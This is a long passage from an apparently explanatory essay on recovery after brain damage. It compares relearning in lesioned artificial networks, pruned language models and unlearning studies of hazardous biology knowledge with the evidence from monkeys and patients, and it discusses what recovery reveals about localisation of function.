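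The amount of activity in a pathway was also a poor guide to its contribution. Chang and Lambon Ralph measured how well each layer's activity patterns distinguished the words from one another. After severe left damage, the network's accuracy during relearning correlated at only 0.09 with the amount of output activity from the right pathway, but at 0.64 and 0.69 with this measure in the two right-hand layers. The right pathway became active soon after the damage, but its patterns took longer to become useful. If brains behave similarly, a scan that shows only increased right-hemisphere activity cannot show how much that hemisphere contributes to speech.

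The network shows that unequal capacity and ordinary relearning are enough to produce these findings, but it cannot show that patients recover this way. Makin and Krakauer cite it to support their view that the right hemisphere contributes to healthy language. But Chang and Lambon Ralph built in that assumption by giving the network a right pathway and training it on the same task. The network also recovered from right-sided damage more easily than patients do, and it had no grammar or word meanings to relearn.

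Chang and Lambon Ralph report that a single pathway needed at least 30 units per layer to support the task. A network that had only its right pathway from the beginning might therefore learn to repeat words, whereas one that lost most of its left pathway after training recovered only in part. This resembles the difference between injury in newborns and injury in adults. But the damaged networks also had noisy connections and received a third as much training after the damage as before it, and Chang and Lambon Ralph attribute the incomplete recovery to the right pathway's limited capacity. To test for an effect of age, they would have to apply the same damage at different points in training and then give every network the same amount of further training.

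## Artificial networks that relearn what was removed

An experimenter can copy an artificial network exactly, damage the copy, retrain it, and then return to the same damaged state and try something else. Nobody can do this with a patient or a monkey, so networks are well suited to studying savings, the faster relearning of something learned before. A damaged network that quickly relearns a task may have kept part of its earlier learning, or the task may be quick to learn. Training a second network that has the same damage but never learned the task would distinguish these explanations, but not every experiment includes this control.

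### Words that came back without practice

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described an early case in a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). They trained a network to link written words to meanings, then damaged it by adding random noise to its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. When they retrained the network on some of the words, it also improved on the words left out of retraining.

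This can happen because the same weight affects the answers to many items. Suppose a network has two inputs, each with one weight, and its answer is the sum of the weights whose inputs are switched on. Item A switches on both inputs, and item B switches on only the first. If training has set the weights to 3 and −5, the answers are −2 for A and 3 for B, and both are correct.

Damage now raises the first weight from 3 to 5. The answers to A and B become 0 and 5, each too high by 2. The experimenter retrains the network on A alone. The usual learning rule divides the correction equally between the two active inputs, so their weights drop to 4 and −6. The answer to A is correct again, and the answer to B has dropped from 5 to 4, which halves its error without any practice on B.

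After other damage, retraining on A can make the answer to B worse. If the damage raises the second weight from −5 to −3 instead, the network still answers B correctly, with 3, until retraining on A lowers the answer to 2. But the gains are larger than the losses when error is measured in the usual way, by squaring it, and B's average squared error across the two kinds of damage falls from 2 to 1.

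An untrained network gets no such benefit. With both weights at 0, its answer to B is 3 too low. Learning A moves both weights to −1, which makes the answer to B 4 too low. Practice on A helped the damaged network because its old weights had worked for both items, and retraining brought the weights closer to those old values. Stone and Jupp, in *Free-Lunch Learning*, prove that this effect necessarily follows from distributed storage, in which each association depends on many shared weights. They note that something similar seems to happen when people relearn part of a forgotten language.

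Items can also improve for reasons unrelated to the original learning. If A and B had called for similar answers, learning A would have helped even an untrained network with B. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* calls this generalisation, and reserves "recovery" for improvement that depends on the original learning. In its simulations, networks with hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, showed recovery without generalisation. Recovery was greater when the weights moved further back towards their old values. Networks without hidden units did not separate the two effects, and the two-weight example does so only because its items call for conflicting answers.

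### Where the damage falls

Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, used such a network to explain why therapy on some words also helps certain patients read words they haven't practised. One such patient, EE, had trouble getting from written words to their meanings after a fall damaged the left side of his brain. Max Coltheart and Sally Byng taught him 12 of 24 words spelled with "-ough", using cards with picture clues. His score rose from 4 to 12 on those words and from 1 to 7 on the other 12. In a second study, he went from 44 to 100% correct on practised words and from 44 to 85% on unpractised ones. His reading had been stable before that therapy, so spontaneous recovery is an unlikely explanation. Other patients improved only on the words they practised.

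Plaut trained a network to turn the spellings of 40 short words into patterns of meaning. He then removed enough connections in one of two places that the network could read only about 20% of the words. He retrained it on half of the words, reset it to its damaged state, and retrained it on the other half.

After damage within the part that handles meaning, the network read more than 90% of the practised words correctly in under 20 passes through the list, and its accuracy on unpractised words rose from 20% to 68%. After damage to the connections leading from the letters, it needed more than 40 passes to reach the same level on the practised words and did not improve on the unpractised ones.

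Plaut argues that practice on one word helps another when both need similar changes to the weights. Connections within the meaning part of the network turn a rough meaning into an exact one. When these are damaged, words with related meanings, such as "cat" and "dog", need similar corrections. The connections from the letters have to give "cat" and "cot" very different meanings although they look alike, so a change that helps one does little for the other. On this account, how far a patient's improvement spreads to unpractised words is a clue to where the damage lies. Plaut (1996) developed the work towards a theory of rehabilitation in a longer article.

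This explanation mixes recovery with generalisation. Practice on "cat" might also give some help to a network that had never learned "dog", because the meanings overlap. EE's results are harder to explain by generalisation alone, since the meaning of "cough" can't be inferred from the meaning of "bough".

### Pruning half of a small language model

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied the question in language models, though small ones even for that time. DistilBERT, the model with the most striking result, has 66 million weights and had already learned from large amounts of general text. Lo and colleagues then fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a particular task, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news reports. This took three epochs, or full passes through the training examples.

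They ranked all the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. Then they retrained the model on the same task. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

DistilBERT's average F1 over three runs fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the pruning. Two epochs of retraining brought it back to 0.915, and eight epochs to 0.928. For place names alone, F1 in one run fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and recovered to 0.941 after two epochs.

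Lo and colleagues also looked for where the concept of a place name had reappeared. Before pruning, the last of the model's seven layers held 22% of the neurons that ranked in the top half. After pruning and retraining, it held 9%. The share in layer 4, in the middle of the model, rose from 14% to 20%. One neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus". The researchers concluded that the concept had moved to earlier layers, into neurons already "primed" for it because they represented something similar.

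The evidence for a move is weak. A ranking always has a top half, even if no surviving neuron represents place names well. The pruning was also uneven. If the layers are equal in size, it removed about 77% of the neurons in the last layer but only 47% of those in layer 4. Because few neurons remained in the last layer, its share would have dropped even if the concept had not moved. Lo and colleagues say they adjusted for the number of surviving neurons, but they also report that the most responsive neurons were still in the later layers after retraining.

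In DistilGPT2, another of their models, the starting point is unclear because the last layer of the unpruned model holds 26% of the top-ranked neurons in one table and 7% in another. The claim about primed neurons has a similar problem. When Lo and colleagues pruned the concept of a person's name instead, the last layer had the highest average ranking for it after retraining. But the words its neurons responded to had an average similarity of only 0.04 to the words they responded to before, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

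None of this shows that the retrained model depended on the newly responsive neurons. The rankings are a kind of map and have the same limits as the maps of monkey cortex. It would have been easy to test this dependence with a second lesion, by setting those neurons to zero and checking whether the model could still find place names.

### Relearning or just learning

Two epochs of retraining may not be fast, since the original fine-tuning took only three. Lo and colleagues report the fine-tuning score only after the third epoch, so the intact model might have passed 0.915 within the first. Retraining would then have been slower than the original learning.

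Savings is usually expressed as a proportion:

savings = 1 − (time to relearn / time to learn for the first time)

Savings in a damaged network should be measured against first learning in a network with the same damage. Lashley's 1926 experiment on rats included this comparison. First learning took an average of 122 trials and relearning took 45, a savings of about 63%. The equivalent for DistilBERT would be to prune the same neurons before fine-tuning, then train the model on names for the first time. If it reached 0.915 in two epochs, the savings would be zero. The surviving half still had what it had learned from general text, which may be enough for it to learn names quickly.

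DistilGPT2 gives another reason for doubt, because Lo and colleagues also pruned a random half of its neurons for comparison.

| F1 score of DistilGPT2 | Top-ranked half removed | Random half removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.507 | 0.453 |

Removing the half of the neurons ranked most important did far less harm than removing a random half. Lo and colleagues say they expected this, since random neurons probably don't represent any coherent concept. But that should make random pruning less harmful. A simpler explanation is that the ranking did not find the neurons DistilGPT2 needed most. That would also explain why the model recovered faster after targeted pruning, since it had less to recover.

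Both versions ended up better than the unpruned model, one of them by a wide margin. DistilGPT2 had evidently not learned all it could in three epochs, so at least part of the later improvement was new learning. Training an unpruned copy for eight more epochs would have shown how much. DistilBERT has no random-pruning comparison, so its collapse to 0.034 may show only that the model works badly with half its neurons missing.

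### Retraining on some facts and testing others

The same difficulty arises in unlearning, when developers try to make a language model forget something. The model may stop giving an answer because its weights no longer contain the information, or because the information is still there but harder to access. Researchers had often tried to tell these apart by measuring how fast the model relearned the information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that this test has no reliable baseline, since nobody knows how few training steps would count as fast. Some methods are also designed to make a model harder to retrain, so slow relearning does not prove that the information is gone.

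They begin with a definition of removal. Let *Y* be the true answer to a question, *θ* the model's weights before unlearning and *U*(*θ*) the weights afterwards. The information is gone if

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing gives no help in guessing the other. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the model would have read different text and had slightly different weights. After perfect unlearning, nobody could tell from the weights which year the text had given.

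Deeb and Roger test indirectly whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights. They apply an unlearning method to a set of facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Then they retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. The retraining cannot teach the model the withheld facts, so if the model can answer questions about them again, the information must have been in the weights all along. Hinton and Sejnowski had also retrained a network on some items and tested it on others, but Deeb and Roger's choice of facts largely rules out generalisation.

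The result is a recovery rate:

recovery rate = score of the unlearned model on the withheld facts / score of the original model on them

with both scores taken after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on a model with eight billion weights. For facts the model had picked up in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged its other knowledge. That slightly overstates what survived, because guessing among four options already scores 25%. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 70%, which is 83% of the way from guessing to the original score. Most of the information had still survived.

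The researchers had good controls for both cases, a model that lacked the facts and one that still held them. In one experiment, they used invented people with random years of birth. A model that had never learned these scored at most 31% on the birthdays left out of the retraining, so the retraining itself taught it almost nothing about them. For the other control, the researchers taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained it to withhold them by changing only the second half, so the facts were known to survive. Its score dropped to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised its score on the others to 83%.

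The results were different for birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. One unlearning method again left most of them recoverable, but recovery rates were below 35% for the other two. Those two may have removed nearly everything, since a model that had never seen the birthdays would have a rate of about 31% if the original model scored close to 100%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and that such changes are easy to reverse. They tested only one set of facts learned this way, but experiments that remove knowledge soon after teaching it to a network may underestimate how well older knowledge survives.

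A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If each fact were blocked in a different part of the network, unblocking some would leave the rest blocked, and the model would seem to have forgotten them. The test also needs independent facts, so it does not suit skills such as programming or reaching for a food pellet, in which practice on one problem or reach helps with the next.

### Models that never saw the text

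O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, supplied the missing baseline for relearning speed. They asked whether leaving material out of a model's training is a better safeguard than suppressing it afterwards. The material was biology that could be relevant to biological weapons, and they measured the models' knowledge with a public test designed as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

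O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on the same amount of text. One was trained on unfiltered text, and others on text without the documents that a filter had flagged. The strictest filter removed between 8 and 9% of the total. They also gave the unfiltered model extra training designed to scramble its internal activity on the topic. This suppression and the filtering lowered scores on the biology test by comparable amounts.

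When O'Brien and colleagues trained the suppressed and filtered models further on unrelated encyclopedia text, some of the suppressed knowledge returned, but the filtered models' scores did not change. This is strong evidence that the suppressed model had retained the knowledge, because if the encyclopedia text had been teaching the biology, the filtered models should have improved too. The finding fits a proposal by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place.

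When the retraining text did cover the topic, the filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as long as the suppressed ones. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this a large amount of training in absolute terms. But the difference between the two kinds of model measures savings, since they had the same design and retraining.

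This comparison may overstate the savings somewhat. The filter was deliberately broad and probably removed background biology along with its target, so the filtered models may have learned slowly partly because they lacked that background. An ideal comparison would leave out only the facts in question, which is easy to do with invented birthdays but hard with a real science.

Test scores can also rise while a model still lacks the knowledge being tested. One way of interfering with the filtered models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly well, but it failed on a version of the test that wasn't multiple-choice. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had picked up general tricks for choosing between options. A model can reach the right answer by another route, like a rat that gets its pellet by turning its whole body. The filtered models also did well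 when the question came with a passage containing the answer, since they could still read and use facts they lacked.

For some behaviours, leaving examples out of the training data makes little difference to how easily a model learns them later. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, trained on data filtered to remove toxic text, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. A model that has seen little of a behaviour may therefore learn it about as fast as another model relearns it, in which case fast relearning is not evidence that the behaviour was retained.

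### How far the comparison with brains goes

Kleim and Jones (2008), in *Principles of Experience-Dependent Neural Plasticity*, write that researchers believe plasticity underlies both learning in the intact brain and relearning in the damaged one. If so, a network's learning procedure is a reasonable tool for studying its recovery, though it differs from rehabilitation in several ways.

| | Retrained network | Recovering brain |
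|---|---|---|
| What practice can change | Usually every surviving weight | An unknown mixture of connections, excitability and strategy |
| Signal for learning | The correct answer, and a calculated correction for each weight | Success or failure, sensation, a therapist's advice |
| The removed part | Usually stays removed | Dead neurons stay dead, but silenced ones can revive and new fibres can grow |
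| Comparison without the original learning | The same design, trained without the material | Other animals, operated on before training |
| Second lesions | As many as needed, each on a fresh copy | One or a few per animal |

The learning signal is probably the largest difference between these networks and injured brains. All the networks in this section learned from examples with known answers, as did the one Chang and Lambon Ralph built to model aphasia. A woman who drops a bead can feel that her grip failed, but her neurons receive no signal showing how much each contributed to the failure. She can also give up on the weak hand and use the other one. Networks may therefore recover faster and more completely than brains with a comparable amount of tissue left. If a network still fails to recover, the remaining part probably lacks the capacity. Recovery shows that the remaining part is sufficient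 in principle, but not that a patient could regain the function through practice.

Spontaneous recovery has no good counterpart in these experiments. A pruned network has no swelling to go down, and it does not improve over time without training, though some networks immediately compensate for part of a loss with no change in their weights. *Rehabilitation of brain damage* tries to cover both spontaneous recovery and recovery through practice by sorting damaged circuits by how many connections they have lost. A circuit with a small loss tends to recover by itself, while one with a major loss does not recover, so the patient has to compensate. For a circuit with an intermediate loss, the outcome depends on precisely targeted input. The paper builds this scheme into a network model. The scheme is a plausible way to divide patients, but a doctor would need to know in advance how much of a circuit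 had survived.

Networks can also help researchers interpret patients' symptoms. Most patients in studies of reading have had months to recover, so their errors reflect relearning as well as damage. A researcher who compares them with a freshly damaged network may therefore look for the wrong pattern of errors. In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that reads single words, then retrained it before comparing it with patients. They wanted to see whether relearning helps to produce surface dyslexia, in which people have particular trouble reading uncommon words that break the usual rules of spelling.

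The main advantage of networks is the controls they allow. Plaut could retrain the same damaged network on one set of words and then on the other, which rules out differences in the difficulty of the sets or the determination of the patients. Deeb and Roger could hide facts in a known place and check that their test found them. O'Brien and colleagues could train an otherwise similar model without the material. The closest equivalent to this last control in animal research is a group like Lashley's untrained rats, no two of which had the same lesion.

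Repeated ablation is the least used of these advantages. It could help with the doubt left by the macaque experiments, where an intact M1 may have masked the contribution of premotor cortex. In DistilBERT, an experimenter could identify the neurons that came to respond to place names during retraining, then remove them from both the retrained model and a copy of the original. If only the retrained model failed, the reason might still be that the original had other neurons that could do the same job. To check, the experimenter could prune just enough of the top-ranked neurons from another copy of the original to weaken it, then also remove the group tested earlier.

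## What recovery shows about whether the lost circuit was necessary

A circuit can be necessary for an ability in at least three senses. When a monkey, a patient or a pruned network regains the ability after losing the circuit, the recovery is evidence against necessity in only some of those senses.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

Suppose a town's only bridge collapses and nobody can cross the river for two months, until a ferry service starts. The ferry shows that the town can eventually manage without a bridge, even though it couldn't on the day of the collapse.

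A circuit was necessary at the time of injury if the system, as it then worked, could not perform the function without it. The evidence for this is the immediate loss of function. Performance two months later is irrelevant because the system may work differently by then.

A circuit can also be necessary for learning. An animal that relearns a skill after losing the circuit shows that it can relearn without it, but other areas may have kept something from when the animal first learned with the circuit intact. Testing whether first learning requires the circuit means removing it before any training, as Lashley did with the rats that still learned to choose the lit alley at the normal rate.

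The strongest claim is that a circuit is necessary however the brain reorganises, so no amount of time or practice could restore the ability without it. A single genuine recovery without the circuit refutes this. Elimari and Lafargue (2020), in *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind*, cite a man whose left hemisphere surgeons removed when he was five. At 26 he had above-average language and intellectual abilities, so his brain had reached an organisation that supported language without the left hemisphere. A fifty-year-old's brain may be able to reorganise in fewer ways, so we can infer little about adults from this case.

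If a circuit is necessary under every organisation the brain can reach, it is also necessary at the time of injury and for learning. The reverse doesn't follow, so recovery without the circuit refutes the first claim but doesn't show that the circuit was unnecessary at the time of injury or for learning.

Lasting loss of a function also doesn't prove that no other organisation of the brain could support it. The patient may have had too little practice, or the wrong kind, to develop one that would have worked.

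### Recoveries that prove less than they seem to

Recovery is compatible with even the strongest claim that a circuit is necessary if part of that circuit survived the injury. Liu and Rouiller's two macaques seemed to have no M1 hand area left, but Hoogewoud and colleagues report that stronger currents still evoked hand movements at some M1 sites in both animals. Silencing M1 also slowed the animals' grip in the horizontal slots, so the lesion had probably left some useful M1 tissue.

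A lesion can also destroy one part of a circuit completely and still leave the circuit another route. One of the Fribourg laboratory's monkeys, treated with the antibody that promotes fibre growth, regained its full score on the pellet board after a spinal cut had destroyed the entire corticospinal territory on one side of the neck. Corticospinal fibres on the uncut side can grow branches that cross the midline below the injury. The monkey's recovery therefore shows that it could do the task without the tract on one side, but not without the corticospinal system as a whole.

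Temporary depression of intact tissue complicates the argument. If the depressed tissue belonged to the circuit in question, the circuit itself came back, so the recovery is not evidence that the animal can do without it. If the depressed tissue lay elsewhere, the destroyed circuit may not have been necessary even at the time of injury. An animal might fail a task in the first week because of this depression, then succeed once it fades, without any reorganisation. It would then be true that the destroyed circuit was unnecessary, but the recovery alone could not establish this.

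Finally, the ability that returns may not be the one the animal lost. Hoogewoud and colleagues write that within a few days of the injury, an untrained observer could hardly tell their injured monkeys from intact ones in their enclosure. Yet on the pellet board, the affected hand could score zero for weeks. The M1 hand area may be unnecessary for climbing and holding food, but someone who watched only the enclosure might have concluded that it was unnecessary for using the hand at all. A claim that a circuit is necessary therefore has to name both the task and the level of performance. One monkey with a cortical lesion levelled off at 38% of its old score, so the lost tissue might still be necessary for the other 62%, however the brain reorganises.

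### Losses that are hard to interpret

An immediate loss of function can also mislead about which damaged structure was necessary. In the nineteenth century Paul Broca described a patient, Louis Victor Leborgne, who could hardly speak and had damage to the left frontal lobe. Generations of students learned that the damaged area, now called Broca's area, was the centre for speech. Elimari and Lafargue describe a modern reconstruction in which the lesion had also damaged three long fibre tracts, by an estimated 55 to 77%. Leborgne's loss of speech shows that he needed something the lesion destroyed, but that could have been the tracts, the cortex or both.

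A lack of impairment after brain damage can also mislead. Diffuse low-grade gliomas are brain tumours that grow slowly along the fibres beneath the cortex. Surgeons can often remove them, along with a large amount of brain, with little impairment to the patient. One patient, PR, lost 200 cm³ of tissue from the front of both frontal lobes. Afterwards PR scored normally on standard tests of planning and self-control, and above average on metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking. Elimari and Lafargue argue that this would be impossible if such functions were localised.

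That conclusion is too strong because, as Elimari and Lafargue themselves say, these tumours grow slowly enough for the brain to reorganise before surgery. Suppose area A supports an ability in year 0, then a tumour gradually invades A over ten years while area B takes over more and more of its function. When surgeons remove A in year 10, the patient keeps the ability. The operation shows that A was not necessary in year 10, but A may have been indispensable in year 0. Functions in PR's brain could have been localised throughout, even if their locations changed.

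For the same reason, comparisons between these patients and stroke patients are hard to interpret. Elimari and Lafargue report that 93% of patients are free of functional impairment within a year of surgery for a low-grade glioma, whereas more than 70% still have some impairment up to 11 years after an acute stroke. Slow damage probably gives the brain more chance to adapt. But surgeons also plan these operations, and often stimulate the awake patient's brain to find tissue they should spare, whereas a stroke can destroy that tissue.

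### Reading the pattern of results

The table below assumes that the first lesion was complete, that the loss did not come from temporarily depressed tissue, and that the original ability came back. The first three patterns concern the lost circuit, and the rest concern a second area that might have replaced it.

| Immediate loss | Recovery | Second lesion after recovery | Same lesion in an intact animal | What the pattern supports |
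|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not applicable | None | None | The circuit was not necessary at the time, unless another area replaced it at once |
| Yes | No | None | None | The circuit was necessary at the time, and perhaps under every organisation |
| Yes | Yes | None | None | The circuit was necessary at the time, but not under every organisation |
| Yes | Yes | No effect | Any result | The recovered ability does not depend on the second area alone |
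| Yes | Yes | Ability lost again | None | The second area is necessary now, and may always have been |
| Yes | Yes | Ability lost again | Ability lost | The second area was necessary all along, so there is no sign of takeover |
| Yes | Yes | Ability lost again | No effect | The animal relies more on the second area, through takeover or the loss of a backup |

Most of the cases described so far fit one of these patterns, though few of them meet all three assumptions.

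| Case | Immediate loss | Recovery | Second lesion and control | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaques, M1 hand area | Yes | Usually partial | Silencing dorsal premotor cortex impaired the hand, but had not done so in other, intact monkeys | Greater reliance on premotor cortex, with help from surviving M1 |
| Squirrel monkeys, part of the M1 hand area | Loss of skill | Yes, some with new movements | None | The lost part was necessary at the time for the old level of skill |
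| Lashley's rats, occipital cortex | Yes | Yes | No other region abolished the habit; intact rats had also kept it after lesions elsewhere | Necessary at the time but not for relearning; no single substitute found |
| Adults with aphasia | Yes | Often partial | Right-sided stroke or sedation impaired speech again; right-sided strokes alone seldom do | Greater reliance on the right hemisphere, for language or for moving the mouth |
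| Left-sided stroke at birth | No language to lose | Normal language in a selected group | None | The usual language areas were not necessary for learning language |
| DistilBERT, half of its neurons | Yes | Nearly complete | None | The removed neurons were not necessary under every organisation |

The macaque experiments come closest to a complete test, but even they fit only the last pattern in the first table, which does not distinguish takeover from the loss of a backup. Adding rows to the table would not remove that ambiguity, because a lesion can show that the animal needs an area without showing what the area does.

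### What a substitute area might be doing

Suppose a woman loses the ability to repeat words after a left-hemisphere stroke and then regains it. A later test shows that she now depends on an area in the right hemisphere. There are at least three possible explanations.

The right-hemisphere area may have changed its computation. For example, it may have followed the rise and fall of a voice before the stroke and now put consonants and vowels in order. Or it may apply an old computation to a new input, for example by ordering the sounds in a word as it used to order the notes in a melody. She may also be using a different strategy, in which she hears "cup", thinks of a cup and names what she is thinking of. The area might then help her with the meaning, as it always did.

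A made-up word such as "blick" would help to reveal the third possibility, because she can't use its meaning to repeat it. If she can repeat "cup" but not "blick", or sometimes says "mug" instead of "cup", she is probably using a new strategy. It is harder to tell whether the area's computation has changed or only its input, because nobody recorded what the area did before her stroke. The answer also depends on how specifically a researcher describes the computation. "Putting sounds in order" covers both melodies and words, so it would count as an old computation, but "putting consonants in order" would count as a new one. Makin and Krakauer's requirement of a new computation has the same problem.

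De Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, think such cases challenge the usual way neuroscientists explain an ability, which is to divide it into computations and assign each one to a part of the brain. This works only if the assignments are reasonably stable. Recovery suggests that they are not, or that several circuits could already do the task before the injury, a property biologists call degeneracy.

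### Should a takeover have a cost?

De Wit and Matheson point out that an area repurposed to perform the lost computation should lose its earlier function. A patient might regain speech but become worse at something else. They write that reports of one function disappearing as another recovers seem to be largely absent from the patient literature.

Defenders of takeover can answer that the area had spare capacity, so it does both jobs. De Wit and Matheson reply that brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain, so it would be puzzling if so much of it had been underused.

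The argument that spare capacity would be wasteful is not very strong, because that capacity becomes useful when the brain is damaged. Ptak and colleagues count resistance to damage among the benefits of redundancy. Elimari and Lafargue go further and suggest that brain injuries over evolutionary time favoured individuals who could recover. This is speculative, but it gives a reason why a brain might have spare capacity.

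The lack of reports of lost functions is better evidence, though doctors might overlook a loss. They seldom know how well a patient could judge distances or recognise tunes before a stroke, and they mostly test the abilities the stroke impaired. A loss may also appear only when demand on the area is high. If an area can handle 100 units of work, and its old and new jobs take 60 each, a patient will do either job normally but struggle to do both at once. Testing people on two tasks together, before and after an operation, would be a fairer test of the prediction. Crowding is the nearest thing to a known loss of this kind, and the evidence for it is mixed.

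Recovery of one function might also shift another to a different part of the brain. Ptak and colleagues describe a study of people with different amounts of schooling in reading. In those who could not read, faces activated the underside of the temporal lobe about equally on both sides. In readers, the response to faces was stronger on the right, and reading had encroached on the face-sensitive area on the left. Learning to read seems to have displaced part of face processing. This was ordinary learning in healthy people, but if recovery works similarly, a doctor who looked only for a lost ability would miss such a shift.

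De Wit and Matheson also cite treatment studies in which therapy for the arm improved stroke patients' language rather than impairing it. They find this hard to explain if specialised areas handle arm movement and language separately. But patients' language may have improved because they talked with their therapists, or because therapy made them more alert or motivated. Arm movement and speech might also share a computation that practising either one improves, which would be consistent with computations being localised.

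### The dispute over localisation

That last reply is a common way of defending localisation. Researchers found that skilled action and speech use strongly overlapping areas in healthy people, and proposed that these areas produce complex learned movements of any kind. On this view, which De Wit and Matheson call weak contextualism, the areas contribute to different abilities but always perform the same computation. De Wit and Matheson defend strong contextualism, the view that the task and the activity of the rest of the brain determine which computation an area performs.

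They illustrate this with the pistons of a truck. Normally a piston compresses fuel and air until the mixture ignites, then passes the power on to the crankshaft. In a truck with an engine brake, the same piston can also use power from the wheels to compress air, which slows the truck. Which job the piston does depends on the valves and the ignition.

Some experiments suggest that cortex can behave somewhat like this. In one, people in a scanner watched videos while looking for either humans or vehicles, and the responses of almost every region of the cortex shifted towards the target. In another, sighted volunteers wore blindfolds and practised braille intensively for five days. Magnetic pulses then showed that their visual cortex was contributing to touch. If an area's contribution can change that quickly in a healthy brain, a neuroscientist who removes the area and sees one ability fail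 has learned only what the area did for that ability, in that brain, at that time. This is the critics' best argument, and it doesn't depend on evidence of recovery.

A defender could look for a more abstract description that covers every task, such as "compressing gas" for both of the piston's jobs. De Wit and Matheson object that such descriptions become so broad that they would fit many other parts of the brain, and that nobody can test an area in every possible task. The first objection is good, but the second requires more certainty than any science provides, since a physiologist can say what the heart does without studying every possible activity of the body.

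The limits on recovery are a better defence of localisation. Elimari and Lafargue reject traditional localisation but warn against concluding that areas of cortex are interchangeable. In their account, recovery uses tissue next to the lesion, a changed balance within the damaged network, or newly recruited areas, usually the matching area in the opposite hemisphere. These limits make much more sense if areas differ in what they can do, and only a few have suitable connections and abilities for a given task. If any healthy cortex could do any task, substitutes should turn up anywhere, and a small stroke should never cause a permanent deficit. De Wit and Matheson accept that an area's structure limits what it can contribute, so the two sides are closer on this point than one would expect from their labels.

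Ptak and colleagues add that some of the most useful conclusions from lesions do not depend on where the lesion is. If one patient can still read but no longer recognise faces, and another can still recognise faces but no longer read, the two abilities must rely on at least partly different processes. This conclusion holds even if both patients later recover, and even if nobody knows exactly where their lesions were.

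Studies of recovery could test the two views if researchers made their predictions before the injury. Researchers who think an area has a fixed computation should be able to specify it from experiments on healthy brains, then predict which lost abilities the area can help to restore. Surgery would suit such a test because doctors know what they will remove and can test the patient first. If patients repeatedly came to depend on areas whose supposed computation was useless for the recovered task, the case against fixed computations would be much stronger.
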